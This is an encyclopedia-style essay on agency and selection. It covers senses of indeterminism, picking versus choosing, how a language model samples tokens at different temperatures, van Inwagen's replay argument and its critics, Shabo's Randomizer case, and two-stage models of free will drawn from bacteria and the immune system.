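# Agency and selection in complex systems: who or what chooses when behaviour is not fixed in advance

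## What it means for behaviour not to be fixed in advance

Agency is the capacity of a person, an animal or some other system to act in pursuit of goals. A system's possible outcomes are the things it could do or produce in a given situation. When there are several, a long-running problem in the philosophy of action and the philosophy of mind is to say when the actual outcome counts as somebody's or something's choice. People say that a juror chooses when she votes to acquit, but not that a river chooses when it cuts a new channel, though the water could perhaps have gone elsewhere. Many cases lie between these two, and philosophers disagree about what makes the difference.

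*Free will, determinism, & indeterminism*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, reproduces a passage in which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen describes a woman named Alice who must either lie or tell the truth in a difficult situation. She seriously considers both and then tells the truth. An ant colony with two paths to food may also end up using mainly one, because ants leave scent as they walk and tend to follow the scent of others. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes a word or part of a word at a time, and at each step many continuations are possible.

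The phrase "not fixed in advance" has several meanings. It naturally describes the outcome for Alice, the colony and the model, but an argument can go wrong by switching from one meaning to another.

### Three senses of "not fixed"

In the strongest sense, an outcome is not fixed if the whole of the past, together with the laws of nature, leaves it open. Determinism is the thesis that nothing is ever open in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the world is deterministic if, given how things are at one time, natural law fixes how they go thereafter. This means that a full description of the world at one moment, together with the laws, logically entails a full description of every later moment. The starting description has to cover the whole world, because distant things can affect later events. In the entry's example, Mary stays outdoors a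 little longer because a bright blue star has caught her eye. A month earlier, the light that reached her was still outside the solar system, so even a complete description of the solar system at that date would not have settled what she did.

We can picture the thesis as a replay in which a system and its surroundings return to exactly the state they were in before an open moment and run again. If determinism is true, Alice tells the truth on every replay, but if her decision was undetermined, she might lie on the next one. Nobody knows which is the case. A photon that meets a semi-transparent mirror has a 50 per cent chance of passing through, and on the standard reading of quantum mechanics nothing in the history of the universe determines which way it goes. Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, gives this example in the Brains Blog's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, but adds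 that rival readings restore determinism with hidden variables. Even if photons do behave this way, whether anything in Alice's brain depends on such an event is a further question.

List is more interested in a weaker sense, in which an outcome can be open at one level of description even though a finer description fixes it. He imagines a system whose fine-grained states (micro-states) follow one another over six time steps without ever branching. He then groups the micro-states into coarser macro-states, much as many different arrangements of molecules share one temperature, and the same histories branch when described in terms of these macro-states. Suppose, for example, that micro-state *a* always leads to *c*, and *b* always leads to *d*. If *a* and *b* count as the same macro-state, M, while *c* and *d* count as different ones, N and O, then M sometimes leads to N and sometimes to O,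 even though each micro-state leads to only one outcome. Alice's state of mind could work like this. Many arrangements of neurons could realise the same wishes and beliefs, and some of them might lead to the lie and others to the truth.

Jesús Zamora objected in a comment beneath List's post that such openness is only ignorance. Two exact copies of a deterministic system will always do the same thing, he argued, so a macro-level description that leaves the next state open is incomplete, like a weather report that leaves open whether it will rain tomorrow. List answers that macro-level indeterminism is by definition a relation among macro-states, so pointing to the micro-states does not contradict it. He adds that there may be no bottom level at which to ask what is "really" open. His first point seems right as far as it goes, since the branching is a fact about the histories and does not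 depend on who is looking.

Whether it gives Alice a real ability to lie is harder to say. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, starts from assumptions List is committed to and builds a simple probabilistic model in which physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the level of the agent. The answer depends largely on whether one holds constant Alice's complete physical state or only her beliefs, desires and circumstances.

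In the weakest sense, behaviour is not fixed in advance if observers cannot predict it. The past may still determine an outcome that no one can predict. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until forecasts are useless, and *Causal Determinism* reports mathematical results showing that no intelligence inside a world like ours could compute that world's actual future. Successful prediction does not show that determinism is true either. A thousand tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly include at least one head, even if nothing determines how any single toss will land. So even if a friend could have told us what Alice would do, that does not settle whether her action was physically determined.

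### Chance, randomness and pseudo-randomness

An outcome happens by chance if, just before it happens, it has an objective probability between 0 and 1, meaning a probability that belongs to the situation and doesn't just reflect someone's ignorance. Chance is therefore a feature of the process that produces an outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*, a coin placed heads up looks the same as one that landed heads after a toss, but only the tossed coin shows heads by chance. The entry uses "randomness" for a feature of the product. A sequence is random if it has no pattern, or more exactly if no description much shorter than the sequence itself would reproduce it.

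Chance and randomness can each occur without the other. A fair coin can land heads more than 700 times in 1,000 tosses. That result arises by chance but is not random, because it contains enough long runs of heads for an efficient code to compress it. Icard, a philosopher at Stanford, remarks that there may also be ways of obtaining random objects other than by chance. For example, a researcher who surveys the incomes of everyone born in a minute ending in 7 uses no lottery, but will presumably get a sample as haphazard as one drawn by lottery.

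Computers mostly rely on pseudo-random numbers. A deterministic procedure turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that is patternless for practical purposes, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. One such procedure, the Mersenne Twister, goes through 2<sup>19937</sup> − 1 numbers before it repeats itself. Strictly speaking, its output is not random, because a short program and a seed describe it completely. The output can still come about by chance if the seed does, for example when a program reads its seed from the computer's clock and starts at a chance moment.

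List and Pivato (2013) argue in *Emergent Chance* that objective chance can exist at a higher level even when there is none at a lower level, contrary to the conventional view that a deterministic world has no chance. Their argument is the probabilistic counterpart of List's branching histories and is open to the same objection.

### Selection, agents and control

Selection, in the broad sense used in evolutionary biology, is any process that produces or keeps one of several possible outcomes, with or without a chooser. In *Action as Selection*, McGinn prefers a narrower use. He argues that a car that causes a bridge to collapse selects nothing, whereas a diner who settles on sushi has reviewed the options and rejected pizza and curry. The difference is real, but requiring a mind that reviews alternatives would settle by definition whether an ant colony can select a path, which is one of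 the questions in dispute.

An agent is a system that acts to achieve goals, based on how it takes things to be. Computer scientists often use a less demanding definition. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) quotes a standard textbook on which an agent need only receive percepts and perform actions, which a thermostat arguably does. The more demanding definition requires the agent to have states that are about how things are or how it wants them to be. Philosophers call this property intentionality, which is only loosely related to doing things on purpose. Alice's belief that her friend is ill is about her friend for Alice herself, whereas the word "ill" on a hospital form is about illness because people read it that way. On the usual account, the belief's intentionality is intrinsic and the word's is derived from its interpreters.

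A system has control over an outcome to the extent that it can make the outcome depend on its own goals and information. List points to judges, who attribute a premeditated crime to a person's free will but not the harm a sleepwalker causes. An outcome is up to an agent if the agent has the power to bring about either it or an alternative. An outcome can be open without being under a system's control or up to an agent. A roulette wheel, for example, may leave every number open and control nothing. A chess program with no randomness that always plays the best move it can find still has at least some control over its play.

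### Picking and choosing

Even a clear-headed adult often takes one option without any reason to prefer it. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser gave the classic account of this in "Picking and Choosing" (*Social Research*, 1977). They distinguish choosing, which is taking an option for a reason that favours it over the others, from picking, which is taking one when no such reason exists. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes their definition of choosing: when someone chooses among alternatives, the act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them".

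Suppose a shopper wants one tin of tomato soup and finds two identical tins side by side. She has a reason to take a tin, but no reason to take the left one rather than the right. If she leaves with the left tin, she chose to buy soup but picked which tin to take. The same hand movement is a choice or a pick depending on how it is described, so it makes little sense to ask whether she "really chose" without specifying the alternatives.

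Leibniz held that there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things, because choice must have some reason or principle. In her later essay *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit cites him with approval on choosing, but treats picking as something different that people can still do. She warns against thinking of picking as trivial. A case counts as picking when the reasons are balanced, so even a rescuer who can reach only one of two strangers in equal danger may have to pick.

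Options need not be identical for people to pick between them without a preference. In a review of *Normal Rationality*, a 2017 collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, Pettigrew explains that picking is common because the differences people know about are often irrelevant to them, and they are often unaware of the differences that would matter. People cope by adopting a rule in advance, such as always taking the left-hand tin. Having a rule prevents dithering, but there is no reason for it to favour left over right. An observer who saw a shopper take the left tin a hundred times in a row and concluded that she preferred left tins would be mistaken. Regular behaviour is therefore weak evidence of preference in shoppers, and presumably in colonies and computer programs too.

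*The Concept of Picking* holds that when somebody picks, she falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons, which the paper distinguishes from acting on a hunch or tossing a coin. She is still picking whether the process is deterministic (for example, she takes the left tin because it is slightly nearer her hand) or not.

The line between choosing and picking at random is not always sharp. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses hard cases, in which reasons support each option but comparing them doesn't settle which to take, as might happen when honesty conflicts with kindness. *The Act of Choice* goes further and argues that agents need choice precisely because they often can't judge what is best. On this account, choosing doesn't require a decisive reason beforehand, but it still differs from random picking because the agent often uses abilities in making the choice.

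### How a language model produces the next word

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how they generate text. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary based on the text so far, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A separate part of the system, the sampler, draws one token according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The scoring is ordinary arithmetic, and under controlled conditions it gives the same scores for the same text. Only the draw is deliberately random, although live data, shared hardware and other factors in the system's environment can also make results vary.

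If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. Take an invented example with three tokens. The text so far is "She opened the", and the model gives "door" a score of 2, "letter" 1 and "window" 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probability of "door" is 7.389 / 11.107, or 0.665. At other temperatures the scores stay the same and the probabilities change:

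| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| letter | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| window | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

At a given temperature T, the probabilities of tokens depend only on the differences between their scores. A token that scores one point higher than another is e<sup>1/T</sup> times as likely to be chosen, which is 2.72 times at temperature 1, 7.39 times at 0.5 and 1.65 times at 2. Lowering the temperature therefore concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and raising it spreads probability more evenly.

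The sampler in effect lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a pseudo-random number in that range, and takes the token in whose stretch the number falls. At temperature 1, "door" occupies the line up to 0.665 and "letter" the stretch from there to 0.910, so a draw of 0.72 gives "letter". At temperature 0.5, the same draw gives "door", whose stretch now reaches 0.867. An operator can instead have the program always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. If two tokens tie for most probable, the program typically takes the one that comes earlier in the vocabulary list, the same kind of rule as the shopper's preference for the left-hand tin.

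Whether this procedure leaves the next token open depends on which sense of "not fixed" is meant. The probabilities alone leave it open, but adding the generator's internal state determines it, provided that the model, the text, the settings and the numerical environment stay the same. A user who sees only the text cannot predict the token. Whether it is open in the physical sense depends partly on where the seed came from.

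### The question and five answers

Views differ on who or what, if anything, chooses when one of several possible outcomes comes about. One view is that nobody chooses when chance settles the outcome, because the result is then a matter of luck. Another is that chance only generates options, and the system then chooses among them through an orderly process. Some philosophers hold instead that the agent settles the outcome while more than one is still possible, by exercising a power that is neither prior determination nor luck. Others point to evolution and insect colonies as evidence that selection can happen without a chooser. List holds that a system chooses if its behaviour is best explained by treating it as an agent with alternatives and control over what it does.

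## The view that nobody chooses when chance settles the outcome

Suppose Alice decided to tell the truth, but the past and the laws of nature left it possible for her to lie. If nothing about her or her situation settled which way she decided, it is hard to see what she contributed to the decision going one way rather than the other. Some philosophers conclude that the outcome was luck, even though this openness may seem necessary for the decision to be hers.

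The worry is half of an old dilemma, which concludes that what Alice does is not up to her. If earlier events determine what she does, only one outcome is possible and she has nothing left to decide. If they don't, the outcome is a matter of chance, which nobody controls.

Van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, compares a decision to a fork in a road. Jane must either tell all or go on deceiving, and she has free will on this occasion if she is able to take either fork. He thinks determinism would leave her only one, but he can't see how indeterminism would give her any say over which one she takes.

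Compatibilists reject the first half of the dilemma because they think an action can be up to an agent even if earlier events determined it. Libertarians about free will hold that people have free will and that it requires indeterminism. They therefore have to reject the second half and answer the luck objection. In the general form given in Moore's *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, the objection is that if an agent's states do not determine whether an action occurs, its occurrence is beyond the agent's control and therefore lucky. Moore's example is Maddy, who decides to get a beer and leaves her comfortable couch, though she almost chose not to get up. If everything she thought and wanted was compatible with her staying put, then her thoughts and wants don't seem to explain why she got up rather than stayed.

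According to *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012), van Inwagen takes it as evident that people are morally responsible for some of what they do, and he thinks responsibility requires free will. He therefore concludes that free will is not an illusion and that at least one of the arguments that seem unanswerable must have an answer. Because he cannot say what the answer is, he calls free will a mystery.

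### Van Inwagen's replay argument

Van Inwagen's best-known case for the second half of the dilemma is in his 2000 paper "Free Will Remains a Mystery". He imagines that God replays Alice's undetermined decision a thousand times, and that she sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth. As the number of replays grows, van Inwagen says, the ratio of truths to lies will almost certainly settle at some value.

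In the simplest version, that value is about one half. After a hundred replays, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times. After a thousand, she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. (Each pair totals one more than the number of replays, presumably because van Inwagen also counts the original decision.) The share of truths moves from 52.5 per cent to 49.3 per cent.

A fair coin would give similar totals. In 1,001 tosses we should expect about 500 heads, with a standard deviation of √(1,001 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16, so Alice's 493 truths are well within the expected range. Learning more about her would not help us predict her next decision, because her beliefs, wishes and brain are in the same state before every replay. Van Inwagen argues that the only reasonable explanation of the nearly equal totals is that each outcome has an objective probability of 0.5, with no deeper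 fact that settles which one occurs. When the 727th replay is about to begin, we would then have to regard Alice's decision as we would the toss of a fair coin.

Speaks (2009), in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories*, explains how the argument applies to the one decision Alice actually made, without any replays. That decision began from the same state as every replay, so if what she does on a replay is random, what she did the first time was random too. God's later replays can't have made it random, because whether her decision was random doesn't depend on anything that happens afterwards. The thought experiment illustrates a randomness that, if van Inwagen is right, a single undetermined decision has even without replays.

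The argument also covers uneven splits. If Alice lied in 30 per cent of replays, her decision would resemble the toss of a biased coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time. Van Inwagen thinks it would not help to suppose that the agent herself, rather than an event inside her, causes the decision. In a later version of the argument, a woman named Marie causes the crucial brain event in 30 per cent of replays, and what she will do next time still looks like a matter of chance.

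### Must the proportions settle?

Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, argues that van Inwagen has assumed what he set out to prove. His confidence that the ratio will settle appears to come from the law of large numbers. The law applies to repeated, independent trials that all have the same probability of success, p. If Sₙ is the number of successes in n trials, then for any margin ε greater than 0, however small,

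P(|Sₙ/n − p| > ε) → 0 as n → ∞

As the number of trials grows, the share of successes becomes more likely to be close to p, the probability of success on each trial. We can apply this to a coin because we already believe that it has a definite probability of landing heads. But the replays are supposed to establish whether Alice's lying has a definite probability.

Without that assumption, she might lie on the first replay, tell the truth on the next 9, lie on the next 90, tell the truth on the next 900, and so on. Her share of lies would be 10 per cent after 10 replays, 91 per cent after 100, about 9 per cent after 1,000 and about 91 per cent after 10,000, and it would never settle. Buchak points out that van Inwagen cannot dismiss this sequence as improbable, because nothing in his story gives it a probability. No one can run the experiment to find out whether the share would settle.

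If Buchak is right, a libertarian can agree with van Inwagen that no action with a definite chance of occurring is free, but deny that free actions have such chances. To show that physics might allow this, Buchak draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argues that quantum mechanics gives the probability of a result given that a physicist makes a certain measurement, but not the probability that the physicist will decide to make it. Hájek acknowledges that his reading is controversial and that several interpretations of the theory do imply probabilities for such decisions. Buchak adds that the position will be hard to defend for anyone who thinks decisions are ordinary brain events, because physics would then presumably treat them like other small-scale events.

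The objection to van Inwagen's reasoning is a good one, and Schlosser accepts it in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, but he argues that libertarians still have to give free decisions objective probabilities, for a different reason. A free agent must be able to act rationally, which requires that the reasons she considers stronger generally influence her more. Suppose Alice judges that the case for honesty is far stronger than the case for lying. If her decision is undetermined, her reasons can't guarantee that she will tell the truth, but they can make it more probable, and they do this while she is still deliberating.

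Schlosser does not need these probabilities to be exact. The probability of Alice telling the truth can be "about 0.8", or simply higher than the probability of her lying. Alice does not have to be rational every time either. She might judge that she ought to lie and then tell the truth because of her upbringing, but her judgement and her inclination would both have had some influence. Schlosser concedes that this influence may not strictly require probabilities, though he finds it very difficult to see how else it could work.

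Buchak's proposal has a drawback. If Alice's reasons did not in any sense make honesty more likely, her decision would be even less connected with what she cares about than the result of a biased coin toss is with the coin's shape.

### What the replays could tell us

Even if the proportions settle, it doesn't follow that Alice lacks control. The philosopher Pruss makes this point in a blog post that treats the replays as evidence. He distinguishes three possible results: the share of truths settles somewhere strictly between 0 and 1, Alice does the same thing every time, or the share keeps shifting. If settling is evidence against her control, at least one of the other results must be evidence for it. Otherwise settling would lower our confidence in her control and no result could raise it, so we could have lowered our confidence without looking.

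Pruss thinks that neither alternative would favour control. If Alice did the same thing every time, that would suggest that her character or some outside force compelled her. If the share kept shifting in an orderly way, as in Buchak's sequence of ever longer runs, Alice could not be responsible for the order, because she would have to remember the earlier replays to produce it, and each rewinding wipes her memory. If the share kept shifting without any order, her behaviour would look more random than if it had settled. Pruss concludes that settling can't count against her control.

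Pruss supports this with a calculation. If the replays are independent and each has the same probability p of a truth, then any particular sequence of m truths and n lies has probability pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ, whatever their order. For example, when p is 0.5, truth-truth-lie-lie and truth-lie-truth-lie each have a probability of 1 in 16. A particular sequence that seems to settle is therefore no more probable than one that swings about and ends with the same totals. This is correct, but over many replays far more of the possible sequences settle than swing widely, so we should still expect a chance process to settle. Pruss needs a further assumption to block this reply. He takes the main rival hypothesis to be that no meaningful probabilities apply to the replays at all, so we can't say that settling is any less expected under that hypothesis.

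Pruss's treatment of the case in which Alice always does the same thing is more contentious. A reader of the post objected that a man might save his wife from death in every replay and still do so freely. Pruss answered that if the man has a reason not to save her that his other reasons don't outclass, we should expect him to let her die in some replays. If he has no such reason, Pruss argued, he isn't really deciding between two options.

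Compatibilists will probably side with the reader. They can regard a man who rescues his wife every time, because he loves her, as a model of control. If they are right, one of Pruss's alternatives does favour control, and an even split between rescuing her and letting her die could be evidence against control. Pruss's argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already hold the libertarian view that a free agent must sometimes do otherwise. It gives others less reason to dismiss van Inwagen.

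### Clara and the Randomizer

Laura Ekstrom, a libertarian, objects that van Inwagen's argument seems to work only because the meaning of "chance" shifts partway through. An event might be a matter of chance because its probability was less than 1, given the past and the laws of nature, or because it happened unpredictably and without any intention or purpose. An event of the second kind plausibly isn't an exercise of free will. An undetermined decision is a matter of chance in the first sense, but somebody can still have planned and meant to make it. If van Inwagen means only probability, he needs to give a reason to think that an improbable or merely probable act can't be free.

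In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo replies that van Inwagen needs to show less than Ekstrom supposes. Van Inwagen needs to show only that no action with a probability below 1 is an exercise of free will, perhaps because of further facts about how such actions come about. He doesn't have to show that it is impossible for such an action to be one. Shabo then argues for this weaker claim without using the words "chance" and "luck". He calls his argument the Assimilation Argument because it likens undetermined decisions to the output of a randomising machine.

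Shabo uses "free will" to mean that an agent acts intentionally, could have intentionally done something else instead, and in acting uses an ability to select between the two actions that she could equally well have used by doing the other. He calls this ability a dual power, and when an agent exercises it, what she does is up to her.

The machine in his story, the Randomizer, uses quantum events to light either a red lamp or a white one, each with a probability of 0.5. A woman named Clara can start it by turning a key. It may be up to her that one of the lamps comes on, since otherwise neither would, but which one comes on isn't up to her or anyone else. By turning the key she also accepts a bet, in which she doubles her money if the lamp is red and loses it if the lamp is white.

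What Clara does not know is that scientists placed a second device, the Mini-randomizer, in her head a month earlier while she was having a root canal. When this device works, it scrambles the signals in the parts of her brain involved in deliberation just before she decides. It then leaves her brain in a state from which she is equally likely to turn the key or not. The device is only a test version and works half the time. When it fails, Clara decides unaided, and it so happens that her own deliberation also gives each decision a probability of 0.5. There are therefore four equally probable outcomes:

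| | Clara turns the key | Clara does not turn the key |
|---|---|---|
| The device fails | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The device works | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Shabo imagines returning the world to the moment before the scientists try to activate the device, and replaying it many times. When Clara decides unaided, nothing before her decision differs between the replays in which she turns the key and those in which she doesn't. He then compares the replays in which she turns the key unaided with those in which she turns it after the device has worked. In both cases, just before the decision, her brain is in a state that allows the same outcomes. The same kind of intention forms, and a second later it leads her to turn the key in the same way. Her reasons also make the decision equally intelligible to her, although Shabo allows that a randomised decision does not rest on those reasons in the way an unaided one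 does.

His argument has three premises and reaches its conclusion in two stages:

1. When the device works and Clara turns the key, her decision is no more up to her than it is that the red lamp comes on.
2. It isn't up to her that the red lamp comes on.
3. So her randomised decision to turn the key isn't up to her.
4. If her randomised decision to turn the key isn't up to her, her unaided decision to turn it isn't either.
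5. So her unaided decision isn't up to her.

The argument applies to anyone in Clara's situation. Shabo also extends the conclusion to every action with a probability below 1 just before it occurs, because he thinks an even split is not special.

A libertarian is most likely to reject the premise linking the randomised decision to the unaided one. Unlike the randomised decision, the unaided one is clearly something Clara does, and she does it for her own reasons. Shabo grants both points but doubts that they are enough. A person can make a choice without having any choice about which one she makes. Similarly, Clara had reasons to accept the bet and reasons to decline it, and acting on her reasons for accepting doesn't show that it was up to her which reasons she acted on.

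Shabo also considers an objection about whether the randomised decision is a mental act of Clara's. If it isn't, it differs from her unaided decision, and if it is, it differs from a lamp coming on. He answers that this difference doesn't matter because, although only acts can be exercises of free will, an act isn't one just because somebody performs it.

A libertarian might instead deny that free action requires a dual power. On Ekstrom's theory, an act is free if it results in the normal way from a preference with "undefeated authorization", roughly one that has the agent's proper backing. The device may deprive Clara's preference of that backing. Shabo replies that if two authorised preferences were possible when Clara decided unaided, the backing does not explain how it was up to her which one she formed. If someone blamed her for a decision that turned out badly, she could fairly protest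 that it hadn't been up to her.

Ekstrom suspects that replays trouble people for a different reason, namely that they draw attention to a missing explanation. Clara's hope of winning may explain why she turned the key, but not why she turned it rather than leaving it alone, because she had the same hope in the replays in which she left it alone. Philosophers call the missing explanation contrastive, and Ekstrom isn't convinced that free agency needs it. Shabo is willing to do without a contrastive explanation, but he still wants libertarians to say what makes Clara's unaided decision more up to her than the randomised one.

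### Does openness exclude control?

The Randomizer shows that openness alone doesn't give anyone control. Either lamp could come on, and nobody has any say over which one does. Adding a person doesn't necessarily change this, because the Mini-randomizer could make Clara's decision just as open while disconnecting it from what she wants. A libertarian who says only that Clara could have done otherwise has not yet explained how the decision was up to her.

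Showing that openness takes control away is much harder. Shabo's example makes the unaided and the randomised decisions look alike partly because, by coincidence, both have a probability of 0.5. Suppose Clara learns that the red lamp will come on only once in a hundred times. If she decides unaided, knowing that the bet is terrible might reduce the probability of her turning the key to 0.02. If the device works, the probability will still be 0.5, because the device equalises her options whatever the odds would otherwise have been. Both decisions are undetermined, but only the unaided one depends on her goals and information, which is a form of control.

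Shabo can answer this because he sets aside any influence Clara has over the probabilities. He asks whether what happens is up to her once the probabilities are in place, and a probability of 0.02 doesn't settle that any more than 0.5 does. The example therefore doesn't show that she has a dual power, but it does show that an undetermined decision can be more or less under a person's control. That would be impossible if openness removed all control.

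We already accept something similar when chance comes after a decision. In a note, Shabo considers someone who freely decides to try to shoot another person and succeeds, although the attempt had some objective probability of failing. He allows that the shooting may count as freely willed because the decision behind it was. This case doesn't refute his argument, which concerns decisions that don't inherit their freedom from an earlier one, but it does mean that an outcome can be someone's doing even if its probability was below 1.

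A more modest version of the view avoids the difficulty. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary on a 2025 paper by Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell, accepts that evolved agents have robust causal powers and denies only that indeterminism makes how they use those powers more up to them. On this account, indeterminism need not reduce Clara's control, but libertarians are wrong to think it adds any. The replay and the Assimilation Argument are better support for this than for the claim that an undetermined decision can't be controlled at all.

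The claim that nobody chooses when chance settles the outcome is also too strong. Shabo describes Clara's unaided decision as a mental act of choosing based on her reasons, but he doubts that it was up to her which choice she made. If choosing means taking an option for a reason that favours it over the others, Clara could have chosen to accept the bet even if Shabo's doubt is justified.

In both Alice's case and Clara's, the undetermined event is the decision itself or the brain event that immediately produces it. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* objects to this feature of the replay argument, arguing that van Inwagen is wrong to treat random possibilities as direct causes of actions. Chance might instead affect which possibilities occur to Alice, and she would then evaluate them before acting.

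## The view that chance proposes and the system selects

Suppose chance affects only what occurs to Alice while she is deciding whether to lie. It may or may not strike her that her friend would rather know the truth. She then weighs whatever has occurred to her by what she cares about, and this weighing can lead to only one decision. This is the two-stage model of free will, in which chance helps to generate the options or considerations and an orderly process then selects among them. Its supporters hope to escape the old dilemma in which either the distant past fixes what Alice will do or she decides at random.

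### From James to Heisenberg

In *Jamesian Free Will, the Two-Stage Model of William James*, Doyle (2010) traces the model to a lecture that the philosopher and psychologist William James gave at Harvard in 1884. James asked his audience to consider whether he would walk home by Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street. He imagined taking one street, having the last ten minutes of the universe wiped out, and then taking the other from exactly the same starting point. He doubted that any spectator could say which of the two walks had been impossible. This replay thought experiment predates van Inwagen's version by more than a century.

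The lecture is weaker evidence for a two-stage model than Doyle suggests, because both streets are already open to James when he stands at the door, and he calls the choice itself a matter of chance. His other writings support the model better. In 1880 he compared new ideas to the variations in Darwin's theory, calling them "accidental out-births of spontaneous variation" in an unstable brain. In *The Principles of Psychology* he added that people learn what they can do from movements that first happen at random or by reflex. Once such a movement has left an image in memory, a person can want to repeat it and do so deliberately, so the chance event may have happened years before the decision.

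Quantum physics later gave philosophers a new source of chance. To model how a quantum event might decide a human action, the physicist Arthur Compton imagined in 1931 an amplifier through which a single quantum jump would either set off an explosion or prevent one. According to Information Philosopher's *Two-Stage Models for Free Will*, the philosopher Karl Popper objected that this device does not resemble a rational decision at all. By 1977 he was suggesting instead that quantum events in the brain produce a range of proposals, much as they produce genetic mutations, and that the mind then eliminates the unacceptable ones. He had previously thought that quantum events could lead only to random movements, but he changed his mind because a process that selects from a random repertoire need not itself be random.

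In Daniel Dennett's 1978 version, chance affects what a person thinks of. When she faces an important decision, a "consideration-generator" whose output is partly undetermined produces a series of considerations. She rejects some as irrelevant, perhaps without noticing, and reasons from the rest. If she is mostly reasonable, the considerations she keeps will explain her decision, and someone who knew them could have predicted it.

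In 2009 the neurobiologist Martin Heisenberg extended the idea to animals and bacteria. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating a flagellum, a kind of tail. Rotating it one way drives the bacterium forward, and rotating it the other way makes the bacterium tumble until it faces a new, random direction. Receptors on its surface register whether conditions are improving as it swims. If conditions are improving, it keeps going, and if not, it tumbles again. The bacterium therefore selects a direction only after trying it. Heisenberg suggested that animal brains do something similar internally by activating, discarding and rearranging possible actions, though he acknowledged that researchers had done little work on the physiology.

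Doyle (2013), in *The Two-Stage Model to the Problem of Free Will*, offers his own version to solve a problem with Compton's amplifier. Nobody can explain how a single quantum event would happen at the right time and place to help with a particular decision. Doyle relies instead on the quantum and thermal noise always present in the brain. He calls the noisy generation of ideas the "Micro Mind" and their evaluation the "Macro Mind", though the same neural circuits may do both. During evaluation, the brain averages out the noise, so the decision is "adequately determined", meaning any remaining randomness is too small to matter. If none of the options is good enough, the person can go back and generate more.

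Doyle's evidence that the brain uses quantum noise in this way is thin. He points out that the eye can detect a single photon and the nose a single molecule. This shows that sense organs can respond to very small events, but not that deliberation uses them.

### How the body finds an antibody

Random generation followed by selection is much better understood in the immune system. Each B cell, a type of white blood cell, makes one kind of antibody, a protein that attaches to microbes. *Doyle's Two-Stage Approach to Free Will* (Edwards, 2023) describes the immune mechanism as a possible model for the brain.

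A person produces about a billion new B cells a day, each with a different antibody, but does not have a billion antibody genes. Enzymes in the developing cells cut up the available genes and shuffle the pieces. A few components can combine in many ways. If 30 genes could each be on or off, for example, they would have 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, possible settings.

When a microbe enters the body, some of these antibodies happen to bind to it. The cells that make them multiply, while enzymes replace individual letters in their antibody genes. Their descendants therefore make slightly different antibodies, and the cells whose antibodies bind more tightly multiply in turn. Some become plasma cells, which produce the antibody in bulk. No cell uses the microbe as a mould. The body cannot make an antibody to order, so it makes an enormous variety and multiplies the ones that work.

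Chance determines which mutations occur in this process, but the body controls when and where they happen. The mutation rate rises sharply in response to an invader, but only in a small region of the DNA. Edwards adds that some enzymes give each possible replacement a roughly equal chance.

The physiologists Denis and Raymond Noble call this "harnessing stochasticity", or putting chance to use. *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent* (Noble and Noble, 2025) treats it as a model for choice in general. An organism facing a new challenge is like the immune system facing a new microbe. Random processes generate possible responses, and a comparator finds one that fits the challenge. The Nobles call this comparison "the essential choice process".

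The theory is meant to explain why a free choice can be hard to predict but make sense afterwards. Nobody can tell in advance which options chance will produce, but once the organism has acted, an observer can see how the action fitted the problem. The action need only fit well enough to solve the problem, just as a key need only fit well enough to open a lock. Noble and Noble also think that several responses could be rational in the same situation, so a rerun of the process could end differently.

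They present much of this as speculation, and they use "template" and "fit" metaphorically when they move from antibodies to decisions. The two cases are very different. Binding is a physical property that a laboratory can measure, and a cell that binds better multiplies. We have no comparable way to tell how well an honest answer "fits" Alice's situation, where she may care about both honesty and her friend's feelings.

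### Could a machine do the same?

Noble and Noble conclude that artificial intelligence as researchers currently conceive of it is not an agent and can't bear responsibility. If a book misleads someone, the blame belongs to its author, however much intelligence the book contains, and they think the same is true of a database or a program. A system that always obeys its users or is entirely predictable is a tool, and adding a random-number generator to a deterministic program would not change that. To create an artificial agent, engineers would have to reproduce the way organisms use chance at every level, from the channels in cell membranes to social life. Noble and Noble don't rule this out, but they think success would remove the distinction between the living and the artificial, and they want governments to regulate the research before anyone achieves it.

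They compare agency to poker rather than chess. Chess allows only certain moves, whereas animals and people have to anticipate one another without knowing exactly what the others can or will do. The comparison is loose, because poker has fixed rules too. Poker differs from chess in having hidden cards and requiring players to guess what others will do, but neither feature obviously requires a biological player.

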